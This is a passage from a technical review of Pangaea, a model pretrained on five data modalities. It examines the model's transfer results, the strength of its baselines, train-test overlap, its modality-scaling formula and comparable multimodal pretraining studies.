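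### Audio and point clouds

Pangaea was first trained on audio and point clouds during fine-tuning. The audio tasks are ESC-50, in which the model identifies the source of an environmental sound, and SpeechCommands, a set of short spoken words. The three point-cloud tasks are versions of ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned real objects. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Random weights | Pangaea | Specialist |
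|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 66.4 |
| SpeechCommands | 88.1 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| ScanObjectNN, objects only | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| ScanObjectNN, with background | 80.9 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| ScanObjectNN, hardest version | 75.2 | 78.7 | 77.9 |

The relative gains over random weights on these five tasks average about 8.1%, but Chang and colleagues report 6.5%. The difference is too large to come from rounding, and applying their formula for relative gain to these scores does not give 6.5%.

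The audio gains are large enough to be convincing even from single runs. The ESC-50 test set is a fifth of 2,000 clips, or about 400, so each score has a standard error of a little over 2 points, and the 11-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. On SpeechCommands, the error rate fell from 11.9% to 3.0%. The point-cloud gains are smaller. The objects-only version has 581 test items, and its 2.2-point gain is about as large as the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The 3.5-point gain on the hardest version is more reliable because that version has nearly five times as many test items.

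Chang and colleagues convert audio into images for Pangaea, as Zhang and colleagues did in their own experiments. They turn each clip into a spectrogram of 512 by 128 values and copy it three times to imitate red, green and blue channels. They then cut it into 16-by-8 patches and join neighbouring patches into 16-by-16 squares with three channels. Each square holds 768 numbers, as each image triplet does, and fills the shared matrix completely. Pangaea can therefore process spectrograms through an input layer it already learned in pretraining, when it restored hidden parts of 1.3 million photographs.

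Transfer from images to spectrograms was also known before Pangaea. The specialist model in the audio comparison, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), also started from ImageNet weights in the version that Chang and colleagues fine-tuned. The audio result is best described as image pretraining helping with sound that is represented as an image. This gain is useful, but it does not require any knowledge common to all five modalities. A Pangaea model pretrained on images alone would show how much the other modalities contribute to audio, but the headline comparison does not include one.

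Point clouds are a stricter test because they have no grid and no natural order. The program picks $g$ well-spread centre points, gathers the $k$ nearest neighbours of each, and passes each group of three-dimensional coordinates through a small learned layer. Chang and colleagues borrowed this layer from PointGPT, a model built for point clouds. The layer has to be trained during fine-tuning because Pangaea's pretraining data included no point clouds.

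This does not by itself undermine the comparison, since the control presumably has the same layer with the same random start. The gain of 2 to 5 points would then come from the pretrained blocks behind it. But Chang and colleagues did not run a control with random weights matched in scale to the pretrained ones, so better-scaled weights could explain the modest gains on point clouds.

### How strong the specialists were

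The comparison with specialists depends heavily on which specialists the researchers chose. With random weights, the network scored higher than the specialist on 19 of the 45 tasks and tied on two more. On those tasks, some of Pangaea's lead comes from its architecture or from a weak specialist. On Roman-Empire, a graph task, the specialist scored 65.2%, the random-weights network 85.5% and the pretrained network 88.1%. Nearly all of the pretrained network's 35% relative gain over the specialist existed before pretraining.

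The table specialist was XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The 24 test tables come from the benchmark in a 2022 paper by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux on why tree-based models still outperform deep learning on such data. Chang and colleagues ran XGBoost at its default settings, which makes for a weak comparison on that benchmark because analysts usually tune such methods for each data set. Pangaea's 10.7% average lead over XGBoost comes largely from five regression tables with small errors or weak baselines, where the gaps range from 28% to 67%. On eight of the 24 tables the lead is below 1%.

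Stronger specialists also exist for the two unseen modalities. *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025) lists published ESC-50 accuracies of 85.7% for AST and 96.3% to 98.1% for three later audio models. Pangaea reached 74.8%. The AST that Chang and colleagues trained reached only 66.4%, so the two AST results differ by more than Pangaea's lead over the weaker one. For point clouds, Chang and colleagues compared Pangaea with PointNet++, from 2017. *OmniVec2* lists four newer specialists with ScanObjectNN accuracies of 90.3% to 93.4%, but doesn't specify the version of the test. Pangaea's best score on any of the three versions is 85.7%. The 93.4% score belongs to PointGPT, the source of Pangaea's own point-cloud layer.

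Many of these rivals are larger than Pangaea or were pretrained on far more data of the target kind, and a 20-million-parameter generalist can be interesting without matching them. Chang and colleagues consider BERT-Tiny, the small specialist model for text, comparable in size to theirs. But the claim that Pangaea "surpassed these competitive models on all 45 tasks" covers only seven baselines, and the three for tables, graphs and point clouds had no pretraining. Neither did iTransformer, the forecasting baseline.

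### Tables that appear twice

The pretraining and test tables both come from OpenML, so they may overlap. Of the 24 test tables, 16 share a name with a pretraining table, including Credit, MiniBooNE, Elevators, Diamonds and Sulfur. Chang and colleagues split each test table into 80% for training and 20% for testing, but do not say whether they removed the test rows before pretraining. Pretraining did not use labels as such, but a network trained on the test rows could have learned their features in advance. If those rows included the column to be predicted, the network could have learned its values too.

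As a rough check on the published scores, if overlap explained the gains on tables, those gains should be much larger on the 16 shared tables than on the other eight.

| Test tables | Also in pretraining | Not in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.3% (7 tables) | 1.0% (4 tables) |
| Regression | 14.0% (9 tables) | 9.5% (4 tables) |

The gains are larger on the shared tables, but not by much. Without Pol, whose 40% gain is unreliable, the gain on the shared regression tables falls to 10.8%. Two forecasting sets, Electricity and Weather, also share names with series in the pretraining list. Pretraining improved Electricity by 0.7% and did not improve Weather. The overlap, which the researchers could have avoided, may have inflated the table results a little, but most of the gain seems to come from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining on other tables. Matching names is a crude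 test, because related data can have different names. Both lists, for example, contain several sets of house prices.

### How much the other four modalities added

Pretraining on all five modalities gave results 2.3% better than pretraining on text alone. This is the figure most relevant to cross-modal transfer, and the paper reports it in only one sentence. If the 2.3% is averaged over the same tasks as the 5.4% gain over random weights, text alone produced a gain of about 3%, and adding tables, images, graphs and time series produced the rest.

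Text-only pretraining may have helped with tables and images, which would be fairly strong transfer across modalities. But most of the test tasks are tables, and tables were one of the four added modalities, so the extra 2.3% may equally come from giving each task some pretraining on its own modality, which would not be transfer. Reporting the gain separately for each type of task would settle much of this. Some of the gain may also be due to quantity, because the five-modality collection has more than four times as many samples as the text. Chang and colleagues found that fine-tuned results improved with larger fractions of the same pretraining data, from 20% up to all of it.

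Chang and colleagues interpret the gains as "universal knowledge", which they define as knowledge that holds across modalities and improves performance on later tasks. Because this definition includes the effect it is supposed to explain, any gain over random weights would count, including one that came from a single related modality or from better-scaled weights. They also fitted a formula to their runs on every combination of modalities, in which the benefit grows with the number of modalities and then levels off.

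### Stated limits and the lack of replication

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a black box, supported by experiments with little theory behind them, and that their formula is preliminary and lacks rigorous proof. Some combinations of modalities worked worse than others. They attribute this to how closely the modalities are related but say the cause needs further study. They also tried versions with 3 million and 100 million parameters. At the end of pretraining, the largest was only slightly better than the 20-million version, so they concluded that 28 million samples are too few for it. The larger models overfitted on small target sets, where they recommend LoRA instead of training every weight. They do not list table overlap, the age of the baselines or the absence of repeated runs as limitations.

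The project page links to the September 2025 paper but provides no code or trained weights. The paper names the public software libraries the team used but doesn't link to a repository for Pangaea itself. There appears to be no later version, independent replication or detailed critique. Another group could rebuild the network from the published description, but it would have to guess the fine-tuning settings, which affect the comparison with random weights.

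### Similar models with separate input layers

OmniVec2, by Srivastava and Sharma of the company Typeface, resembles Pangaea in training one shared transformer on unpaired data, but it has a separate input layer for each modality. Pretraining covers audio, video, text, images, depth maps and point clouds. The network first restores hidden pieces of one modality at a time, then of two at once, with attention layers that mix their features. Finally, it learns labelled tasks two at a time, each from a different modality.

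Srivastava and Sharma test OmniVec2 on data sets they call unseen, such as pet photographs, short action videos and ScanObjectNN, where it scored 97.2%. These are only new collections of familiar modalities. They also test it on modalities they call unseen, including infrared and X-ray images, tables, graphs and time series. Infrared and X-ray images go through the ordinary image input layer, so they are about as new to the model as Pangaea's spectrograms. Tables and time series are closer to being new modalities. On a table of census data, OmniVec2 reached 88.1%, against 87.8% for LightGBM, a decision-tree method. On a table of bank customers it came second, with 92.3% against 93.4% for the top method.

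Those scores cannot isolate transfer, because Srivastava and Sharma ran no random-weights control on the unseen modalities. Their forecasting results also contain a clerical mistake, since the main paper and the supplement assign the same four error figures to different data sets. For example, 0.399 is the error for an electricity-transformer series in one and for exchange rates in the other. Pangaea's tests cover fewer new modalities, but each has a control, so they are more useful evidence.

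OmniVec2 offers evidence against Pangaea's shared input layer. Srivastava and Sharma compared separate input layers with a unified one taken from an earlier model. With several modalities in pretraining and separate output layers for each task, the separate input layers scored 90.3% against 86.1% on a photograph task, 88.4% against 85.2% on video and 92.4% against 87.0% on ESC-50. The difference was at most 0.3 points when they pretrained on only one modality, so sharing an input layer noticeably reduced accuracy only when several kinds of data passed through it. Their unified layer differs from Pangaea's triplets, so triplets may not have the same problem. Chang and colleagues did not test Pangaea with separate input layers.

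*Omni-C* (2026) reports a similar problem at the output end of the network. It pretrained a single encoder on unpaired photographs, sound spectrograms and Wikipedia text, with only one modality in each batch. When all three modalities shared a single projection head, the small output network used in training, their representations mixed together and performance fell. Separate heads kept the modalities in distinct clusters and made training stable.

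## Leaving modalities out: does pretraining on more of them help?

To find out which of Pangaea's five pretraining modalities produced its average gain over random weights, Chang and colleagues pretrained the model on all 31 combinations of them, from single modalities to the full set. They fine-tuned each version on the same kinds of task and used the network with random weights as the zero-modality case. They report that performance rises with the number of modalities and call this the "scaling effect of modality".

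Other groups had already run smaller experiments of this kind, and more have appeared since. An extra modality often helped a little, but in most of the experiments something else changed too, such as the amount of data or the number of labelled tasks.

### Where Pangaea's formula comes from

Chang and colleagues treat learning from one modality as a biased coin toss. With probability $p$ the network picks up "universal knowledge" from it, and with probability $1-p$ it does not. They assume that the tosses are independent and that $p$ is the same for every modality. The chance that all of $k$ modalities fail is then $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

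$$1-(1-p)^k$$

They treat this probability as the amount of universal knowledge the network has gained. That makes sense if the knowledge consists of many separate pieces and each modality teaches any given piece with probability $p$, because the formula then gives the expected share of pieces learned.

Fine-tuning also teaches the network something, so they add a constant $c$ that does not depend on the number of modalities, $x$. Their best fit has $p = 0.18$ and $c = 0.14$:

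$$y = 1-(1-0.18)^x+0.14$$

For zero to five modalities, this gives 0.14, 0.32, 0.47, 0.59, 0.69 and 0.77. Each modality adds 82% as much as the one before it, so the first adds 0.18 and the fifth adds 0.08.

### Problems with the fit

The six points behind the curve are heavily processed. Chang and colleagues min-max normalised the results of all versions within each of six task types (text, image, graph and table classification, table regression and forecasting). They averaged each version's scores over the six types, then averaged all versions with the same number of modalities. The points for two and three modalities each come from ten versions, but those for zero and five each come from one.

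This rescaling gives small and large effects equal weight. On the four text tasks, the average F1 score (a measure of classification quality) was 0.775 without pretraining and 0.816 with all five modalities. In forecasting, the average squared error fell only from 0.251 to 0.247. If these were the worst and best results for each type of task, both gaps would be rescaled to 1.

It also changes the meaning of the constant. Chang and colleagues interpret $c$ as knowledge from fine-tuning, but a score of 0 only marks the worst version in the comparison. If the random-weights network had come last on every type of task, it would have scored 0. A fitted value of 0.14 suggests that some pretrained versions did worse than no pretraining, and their chart of combinations marks some results as reductions.

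With the constant included, the curve passes the scale's maximum of 1 at the tenth modality and approaches 1.14. It also cannot predict the effect of a sixth modality, because a new best result would lower all the old scores.

The assumptions behind the formula are also doubtful. It implies that every added modality helps, because each one adds $p(1-p)^k$, which is always positive. But Chang and colleagues found that some combinations seem to contain conflicting information. Giving each modality its own $p$ would let some contribute more than others, but adding one still could never make results worse. Chang and colleagues justify the independence assumption by pointing out that the network reconstructs the modalities in parallel, but all five modalities adjust the same weights.

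A more basic problem is that the average would rise even if nothing transferred between modalities. All six types of task use a modality from the pretraining collection. Of the versions pretrained on one modality, a fifth had the right one for any given task. Of those pretrained on two, two-fifths did, and so on. If pretraining on each modality helped only tasks in that modality, the average would climb in a straight line. The table compares the fitted curve with a straight line between the same end points.

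| Modalities in pretraining | Versions averaged | Fitted curve | No transfer between modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The two never differ by more than 0.08. Chang and colleagues plot their six points without error bars or listed values, so it is hard to tell whether the data favour the curve. Many two-parameter formulas that rise and then flatten would fit the six averaged points about as well.

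They also tested the formula on audio and point clouds, which no version had seen in pretraining, and report that the fitted curve stayed close to the original. These tests rule out a benefit from pretraining on the target's own modality, but image pretraining may still supply most of the benefit on audio. The share of versions that include images also rises by 20 percentage points with each added modality. The researchers had already pretrained an image-only version and every combination that adds other modalities to images, so they could compare these on audio without more pretraining.

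### Whether the amount of data stayed equal

Chang and colleagues do not say whether they kept the total amount of pretraining data equal across the 31 combinations. If each version used all the data for its modalities, the average pretraining set grew from 5.6 million samples with one modality to 28.2 million with five. In their experiments, more data helped even when the modalities stayed the same, so part of the rise in the curve may come from the additional data.

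The paper doesn't give the number of training steps for the smaller combinations either. If every run was as long as the main one, the version pretrained only on graphs would have gone through its 0.9 million samples more than a thousand times, compared with about 35 passes for the full collection. That much repetition could easily make the single-modality versions look weak. A fair test would use the same total number of samples for every run, which the graph data would limit to about 0.9 million unless the graph-only run repeated its data.

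It is also unclear which version did best. According to the text on these experiments, a model pretrained on four modalities generally beat the other combinations, but according to the chart captions, the five-modality model did best. The discrepancy matters because, by the formula, the fifth modality should add 0.08.

### HighMMT: four data sets, one left out

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer*, ran an earlier version of the test with data sets as the unit. Their model, HighMMT, passes every modality through one small shared transformer. They used four collections:

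- MOSEI, with text, video and sound labelled for sentiment
- UR-FUNNY, with the same three modalities labelled for humour
- AV-MNIST, with images and sound recordings of digits
- MIMIC, with tables and time series from hospital patients

They pretrained on one, two or three of these with labels, then fine-tuned on the one they had left out. The scores below are averages over ten runs, and higher is better.

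| Target | No pretraining | 1 source set | 2 source sets | 3 source sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-FUNNY | 63.1 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| MOSEI | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| MIMIC | 67.7 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| AV-MNIST | 70.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 70.6 |

Scores never fall as pretraining includes more modalities, but the gains are small. Individual runs varied by about half a point. Averaging ten of them makes the 1.6-point gain on UR-FUNNY convincing and the 0.7-point gain on MIMIC probable. The 0.3-point gain on AV-MNIST could be chance.

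MIMIC is the most interesting target because it shares no modality with the other three sets, so any gain must have come from text, video, sound or images, or from better-scaled starting weights. Liang and colleagues attribute the larger gain on UR-FUNNY to its complete overlap with the modalities of the source sets. But MOSEI, which has exactly the same modalities as UR-FUNNY, added the least, 0.4 points. Adding the digits brought another 0.5 and the hospital records another 0.7. These gains are too close to rank, so overlap may not be the explanation. UR-FUNNY is also the smallest of the four sets, with 16,514 examples, and small sets tend to gain most from pretraining.

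The results fit Pangaea's formula poorly. Under the formula, each step should be 18% smaller than the one before, but on three of the four targets the final step was the largest. Each added source also brought more data and a new labelled task, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of modality.

Gains also depended on fine-tuning to a single target. One fully shared HighMMT network that handled all the tasks at once scored 63.7 on MIMIC, 4 points below a network trained for MIMIC alone.

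### UnIVAL: from pictures and video to sound

Shukor, Dancette and colleagues (2023) tested in *UnIVAL* whether pretraining on images and video helps a model describe sounds. UnIVAL has a language model at its core, and a separate encoder for each of the other modalities turns the input into tokens. The researchers pretrained the core in different ways, always for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned it to caption the sound clips in AudioCaps.

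| Pretraining of the core | Captioning score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 53.2 |
| Video and text | 57.4 |
| Images and text | 58.4 |
| Images, video and text | 58.8 |

Moving from text alone to images and text added 5.2 points, while adding video added only 0.4. In a companion comparison, another model pretrained on several image–text tasks scored 57.6, which is 0.8 points below the 58.4 in the table and a larger difference than the gain from adding video.

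The same comparison showed that the variety of tasks mattered more. A model pretrained only on captioning images, with 12.8 million examples, scored 54.4. The model that scored 57.6 was pretrained on only 5.6 million examples, but they covered captioning, answering questions about images and locating objects from descriptions. Both models used the same two modalities, and the 3.2-point difference came from more varied and better-chosen training.

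Three features of the design make the result weak evidence of transfer to an unseen modality. The sound encoder had already been trained to classify audio, so sound was not new to the full system. The image and video models had been trained to write captions, while the text-only model had not, so the gain may come from transfer of the captioning task. Every version also started from a pretrained language model, so there is no control with randomly initialised weights.

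Shukor and colleagues also tested a second new task, generating images from text, and found no benefit from adding video to pretraining. On a measure of how well the image and text match, the model pretrained on images and text scored 31.6, the one also pretrained on video scored 31.3, and the text-only model scored 31.0.

### 4M: a fixed budget and modalities made from pictures

Even when every version trains for the same number of epochs, one with more modalities can train on more data. *4M* (Mizrahi, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by training every version on 100 billion tokens. It used existing networks to produce five more modalities from 12 million captioned pictures: depth maps, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), segmentation maps that label every region, object boxes, and features from CLIP. The model receives a random selection of tokens and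 predicts another selection.

*MultiMAE* (Bachmann, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier form of this method, using images, depth and segmentation. Its network receives 98 of the 588 patches in each example. These 98 are shared among the modalities, so the main network needs the same amount of computation however many modalities there are.

Mizrahi and colleagues separated the modalities a network receives from those it must predict. The table shows average losses on later tasks, so lower is better.

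| Input in pretraining | Predicted in pretraining | Object detection | Segmentation | Ten other tasks from pictures | Eleven tasks from one other input | Twelve tasks from two or more inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Pictures | 3.14 | 6.21 | 5.03 | 6.94 | 6.15 |
| Pictures | All seven | 2.90 | 5.99 | 4.74 | 6.91 | 5.93 |
| All seven | All seven | 3.06 | 6.11 | 5.07 | 6.75 | 5.80 |

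Predicting more modalities lowered the loss in every column. Receiving more of them as input helped when the later task used inputs other than plain pictures, such as a curvature map, but it made all three groups of picture tasks worse. Averaged over the five columns, the network that received only pictures had a slightly lower loss, 5.29 against 5.36. A likely reason is that sharing a fixed number of input tokens among seven modalities leaves fewer for the picture.

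In a separate comparison on the same pictures, the full model scored 50.1 on a standard segmentation benchmark, while a version that received and predicted only pictures scored 38.3. The gain is large, but the networks that produced the segmentation and depth maps had learned from other labelled data, so predicting their output passes on some information that the pictures alone did not supply. All the added modalities also describe the same scene as the picture, so this is transfer between closely related data.

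### 4M-21: three times as many modalities

In *4M-21*, Bachmann, Kar and colleagues (2024) raised the number of modalities from 7 to 21. They added human poses, edges, colour palettes, features from two more vision networks and several kinds of metadata, and trained models with encoders of 86 million, 303 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The table compares these models with the earlier seven-modality ones.

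| Encoder | Modalities | Image classification | Segmentation | Depth estimation | 3D object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 7 | 84.5 | 50.1 | 92.0 | 40.3 |
| 86 million | 21 | 84.5 | 50.1 | 90.8 | 42.4 |
| 303 million | 7 | 86.6 | 53.4 | 94.4 | 46.8 |
| 303 million | 21 | 86.5 | 53.4 | 93.7 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 billion | 7 | 87.0 | 55.0 | 96.1 | 48.1 |
| 1.2 billion | 21 | 87.1 | 56.0 | 96.5 | 48.4 |

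Tripling the number of modalities barely changed image classification results. The two smaller models became slightly worse at depth estimation, and all three improved at 3D detection, though the larger two gained only 0.2 or 0.3 points. As in 4M, the additional modalities helped most when the later task supplied more than an image. When it also supplied a depth map, the 21-modality model did better in all nine comparisons (three tasks at three sizes), by 0.2 to 2.7 points. With images alone, it scored 1.6 and 1.4 points lower on one of those tasks at the two smaller sizes.

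The comparison does not isolate the effect of adding modalities, because the training data changed as well. The 21-modality models also learned from COYO, a much larger image dataset, and from web text. When the researchers trained seven-modality models on COYO, the largest scored 56.1 on segmentation, so the gain from 55.0 to 56.0 in the table may come from the additional images. Bachmann and colleagues concluded that the potential for transfer "remains largely untapped".

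### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The best control for quantity comes from microscopy. *CHAMMI-75* (2025) split a collection of cell images into two sets, one containing the two most common types, both based on fluorescence, and the other containing the remaining 12. The sets were almost equal in size, at 278,735 and 281,823 images. The model pretrained on the 12 rarer types did 13% better, which supports the idea that variety matters independently of quantity. But all 14 types are images, so by the definition used for Pangaea this is variety within one modality. The rarer types may also have resembled the test data more closely.

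*MotorSense* (2026) further trained a video model to match video with muscle activity (EMG) and motion (IMU) recorded at the same time from the wearer's arms. The figures are percentages of actions the model recognised correctly.

| Additional signals in pretraining | Kitchen videos, frozen | Kitchen videos, fine-tuned | MotorSense videos, frozen | MotorSense videos, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
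| None | 9.9 | 40.1 | 16.9 | 42.2 |
| Motion | 15.4 | 41.1 | 25.5 | 43.3 |
| Muscle | 16.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 45.3 |
| Both | 21.3 | 43.8 | 35.0 | 47.5 |

Using both signals gave better results than using either one alone in all four columns. The gain is much smaller after fine-tuning, when the network can learn from the target task directly. The two signals together also added more than the sum of their separate gains then, whereas Pangaea's formula has diminishing returns. Each figure comes from one run, so differences of about a point are uncertain.

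Adding modalities can also hurt performance. *MatBind* (2026) trained models to match different descriptions of the same material, including its crystal structure, its X-ray diffraction pattern and its density of states, which describes the energies its electrons can have. As the number of modalities grew, the models became worse at matching crystal structures to diffraction patterns, while matching to density of states hardly changed.

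*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) studied a warehouse robot that lifts parcels with suction cups. Pretraining on colour images, depth and segmentation together could improve predictions of whether a lift would succeed, even when fine-tuning used colour images alone. The improvement was minimal when the system used all three modalities at both stages. Pretraining on the warehouse's own images led to better performance than pretraining on general photographs.

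Srivastava and Sharma also report large gains. OmniVec2 scored 74.2% on a photograph task after pretraining on images alone and 85.4% after multimodal pretraining with a unified output layer. Scores rose from 78.6% to 84.8% on video and from 82.4% to 86.8% on environmental sound. However, the single-modality models only learned to restore hidden pieces of their input, whereas multimodal pretraining also included labelled tasks. UnIVAL gained 3.2 points from more varied tasks, without any new modality, so labels and tasks could account for much of OmniVec2's gain.

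### How much related modalities explain

The largest gains in these experiments came from modalities that describe the same thing as the target data. In 4M, the most useful modality to predict was usually the one closest to the later task. Among networks that received only pictures, the one trained to predict object boxes had the lowest loss on object detection, 2.78, against 2.90 for the network that predicted all seven modalities. Predicting segmentation maps gave the lowest loss on segmentation (5.94, against 5.99 for all seven), and predicting surface normals gave the lowest on the ten other picture tasks (4.66 against 4.74). Predicting only captions gave the worst average loss, 6.03, compared with 5.49 for only pictures. Predicting all seven gave the best average, 5.29, but surface normals alone reached 5.30.

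When the target task is known, choosing one closely related modality may therefore work better than adding many. A broad mixture is useful when the later tasks are unknown, which is the reason Mizrahi and colleagues give for preferring it.

There is much less evidence from unrelated modalities. UnIVAL, 4M and MotorSense all used paired data. Of the experiments that added modalities step by step, HighMMT's transfer to hospital records comes closest to a test with unrelated data, and it gained 0.7 points. Pangaea's modalities are also unpaired, but its averages mix related and unrelated combinations.

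Relatedness is also hard to judge from the type of data. Liang and colleagues measured it by training a network on one modality, fine-tuning it on another, and subtracting the loss of a network trained on the second modality from random weights:

$$T(X_1 \to X_2) = \mathcal{L}_{1\to2} - \mathcal{L}_2$$

A positive value means that the earlier training did harm. Liang and colleagues added the positive values for both directions to get a distance between the two modalities. The digit images in AV-MNIST were at a distance of 20 from the video in MOSEI, although both are visual, while MIMIC's hospital tables were at 0 from the same video. They suggest that MOSEI's video carries little information about sentiment, which may explain why it seems close to so many other modalities. The measure also counts every helpful transfer as 0, so a distance of 0 can mean either that the earlier training helped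 or that it had no effect.

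## Transfer to tasks with little data

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, pretraining helped most on the smallest of the four data sets, which fits a common expectation. A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the target examples. If there are only a few hundred, many settings of its weights fit them equally well, and most of those settings do badly on new data. A pretrained network starts close to settings that already work on some kind of data, so it has less to learn from the target examples.

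A simple calculation shows how fast this advantage could fade. Suppose that a network trained on $N$ target examples has an error of $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that pretraining is worth $N_0$ extra examples. The share of the error that pretraining removes is then

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+N_0}}$$

If $N_0$ is 1,000, pretraining removes 70% of the error with 100 target examples, 5% with 10,000 and 0.05% with a million. But $N_0$ is uncertain, since pretraining on unrelated data may not help at all. Chemists have assumed that it helps. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) explains that developers pretrain molecular models on large, cheap collections of unlabelled structures because labelled measurements are few.

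### The real size of Pangaea's scientific tasks

Chang and colleagues present Pangaea, their network pretrained on five modalities, as a remedy for scarce data in science. They fine-tuned it on 15 scientific tasks and report that it outscored a competing model on each. The largest task is about 9,000 times the size of the smallest. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. "Copied" marks competing models whose scores come from their own papers.

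| Task | Examples | Test set | Measure | Pangaea | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio galaxies (MiraBest) | 1,222 images | 153 or 104 | accuracy | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Marine mammal calls | 1,290 clips | about 260 | accuracy | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Drug use | 1,885 people | about 377 | AUC | 0.756 | 0.708 |
| Blood–brain barrier (BBBP) | 2,050 compounds | about 205 | AUC | 0.941 | 0.930 (copied) |
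| Molecular energy (QM7) | 7,160 molecules | about 716 | mean error | 67.8 | 81.9 |
| Cyclic peptides | 7,451 peptides | 1,490 | mean error | 0.222 | 0.355 (copied) |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 7,831 compounds | 784 | AUC | 0.764 | 0.730 |
| Material band gap | 18,172 materials | about 3,634 | mean error | 161.6 | 253.0 (copied) |
| Share prices | 26,614 movements | 3,720 | F1 | 0.655 | 0.605 (copied) |
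| Exam questions (MMLU) | over 99,800 in training | about 7,125 | accuracy | 27.8% | 26.2% |
| Mathematics papers | 159,175 papers | 39,755 | accuracy | 67.4% | 63.7% |
| Prostate cancer | 584,060 image tiles, 63 cases | 87,001 tiles, 13 cases | accuracy | 79.0% | 70.1% |
| Higgs boson events | 11 million | 500,000 | AUC | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Global temperature | 360 places in training | 65,160 places | root mean squared error | 2.453 | 3.204 |
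| Oil reservoir rock | 13 wells | 4 wells | root mean squared error | 0.075 | 0.106 |

Seven tasks have fewer than 8,000 examples, and four have roughly 100,000 or more. The Higgs training set is more than a third as large as Pangaea's whole pretraining collection, so the task is a strange choice for testing transfer with little data. The prostate task has many tiles but only a few dozen patients, and the reservoir task has many depth readings but only 13 wells.

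Among the tasks scored by accuracy or AUC, Pangaea's lead averages 2.8% on the five with fewer than 8,000 examples and 6.5% on the four largest. The comparison is rough because the rivals differ from task to task, but it doesn't support scarce data as the explanation for Pangaea's lead, since the lead should then be widest on the small tasks.

### How much of the lead came from pretraining

Chang and colleagues state the result of the random-weights control for only two of the 15 tasks. Pretraining improved the score by 7.3% on Tox21 and by 1.9% on cyclic peptides. They chart the comparison for two more tasks, the blood–brain barrier and share trading, without discussing the size of the gain.

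On Tox21, the random-weights network must have scored about 0.71, below the pretrained BERT's 0.730, so pretraining changed the ranking. On the peptides, Pangaea's error is 37% lower than its rival's, but the random-weights network's error was about 0.226, so it too would have beaten the rival easily. Almost all of that lead is therefore unrelated to pretraining. The two data sets are nearly the same size and both contain molecules, so the amount of target data cannot explain why one gain is almost four times the other. The different measures may explain part of the difference.

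Neither result shows transfer to an unseen modality. Pangaea received the molecules as graphs, and its pretraining data included graphs, though those came from academic papers and shop products.

The peptide lead is the largest in the table, followed by the band-gap lead of 36%. Both are measured against scores copied from other papers, which is fair only if both papers tested on the same examples. The choice of test set matters a lot in chemistry, because a random split often puts near-identical molecules in both the training and test sets, while a scaffold split keeps molecules with the same core together and is usually harder. Chang and colleagues used a scaffold split for Tox21 and a random split for the band gap, but don't say how they split the peptide or BBBP data. They also describe the peptide task once as predicting a number and once as predicting a yes-or-no label. The share-price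 comparison is safer because they followed a published split by date.

The researchers ran the remaining competing methods themselves at default settings. On the drug-use task, the competing method was a single decision tree, which is a weak method for a table with data on 1,885 people.

On MMLU, a four-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, guessing gives 25%. Pangaea scored 27.8%, more than five standard errors above chance, so it did learn something, but a student who knew 4% of the answers and guessed the rest would do as well. Chang and colleagues point out that much larger models score about the same, with RoBERTa at 27.9% and ALBERT at 27.1%. All of these scores are so close to chance that matching them is only weak evidence of ability.

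### What a small test set can show

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ test items right, its true accuracy lies, with 95% confidence, in roughly this range:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The paper does not make clear whether Pangaea's 87.6% accuracy on MiraBest is for all 153 test images or only the 104 with confident labels. It is probably for all 153, because 134 correct out of 153 gives 87.6% and no whole number out of 104 does. The 95% confidence interval is 82% to 93% on 153 images and 81% to 94% on 104. The rival's 86.9% matches 133 out of 153, so Pangaea's lead appears to be one image. Confirming a gap that small would take about 17,000 test images if the two models' errors were independent.

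The lead on marine mammal calls is also about one clip. On BBBP, the lead of 0.011 is smaller than the standard error, which is at least 0.015 for an AUC of 0.94 measured on 205 compounds. A different random split could easily reverse the ranking on any of these three tasks. The drug-use result is firmer because Chang and colleagues report that Pangaea beat the decision tree on all 18 drugs, although the same people appear in every comparison.

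The number of images can also make a result look more certain than it is. The prostate test set has 87,001 tiles, but they come from only 13 cases, and tiles from one patient's tissue resemble each other. One unusual case could shift both scores by several points, so the 9-point lead is much less conclusive than it would be if the tiles were independent.

Repeating an experiment on many small samples is a good way to make the overall result more reliable. *Feature Selection for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) predicts the outcome of 157 held-out laboratory tests from 32 labelled molecules each, and repeats this ten times with a new draw of 32 molecules. The average of the 1,570 results is informative, although any single one would be close to useless.

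### Pretraining on artificial tables

That molecular study relies on TabPFN, a transformer that Hollmann and colleagues pretrained on artificial tables. A program generates each table from a random diagram of causes and effects, in which some columns influence others. The network sees some rows with their labels and others without, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta\left(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, X_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}\right)\right]$$

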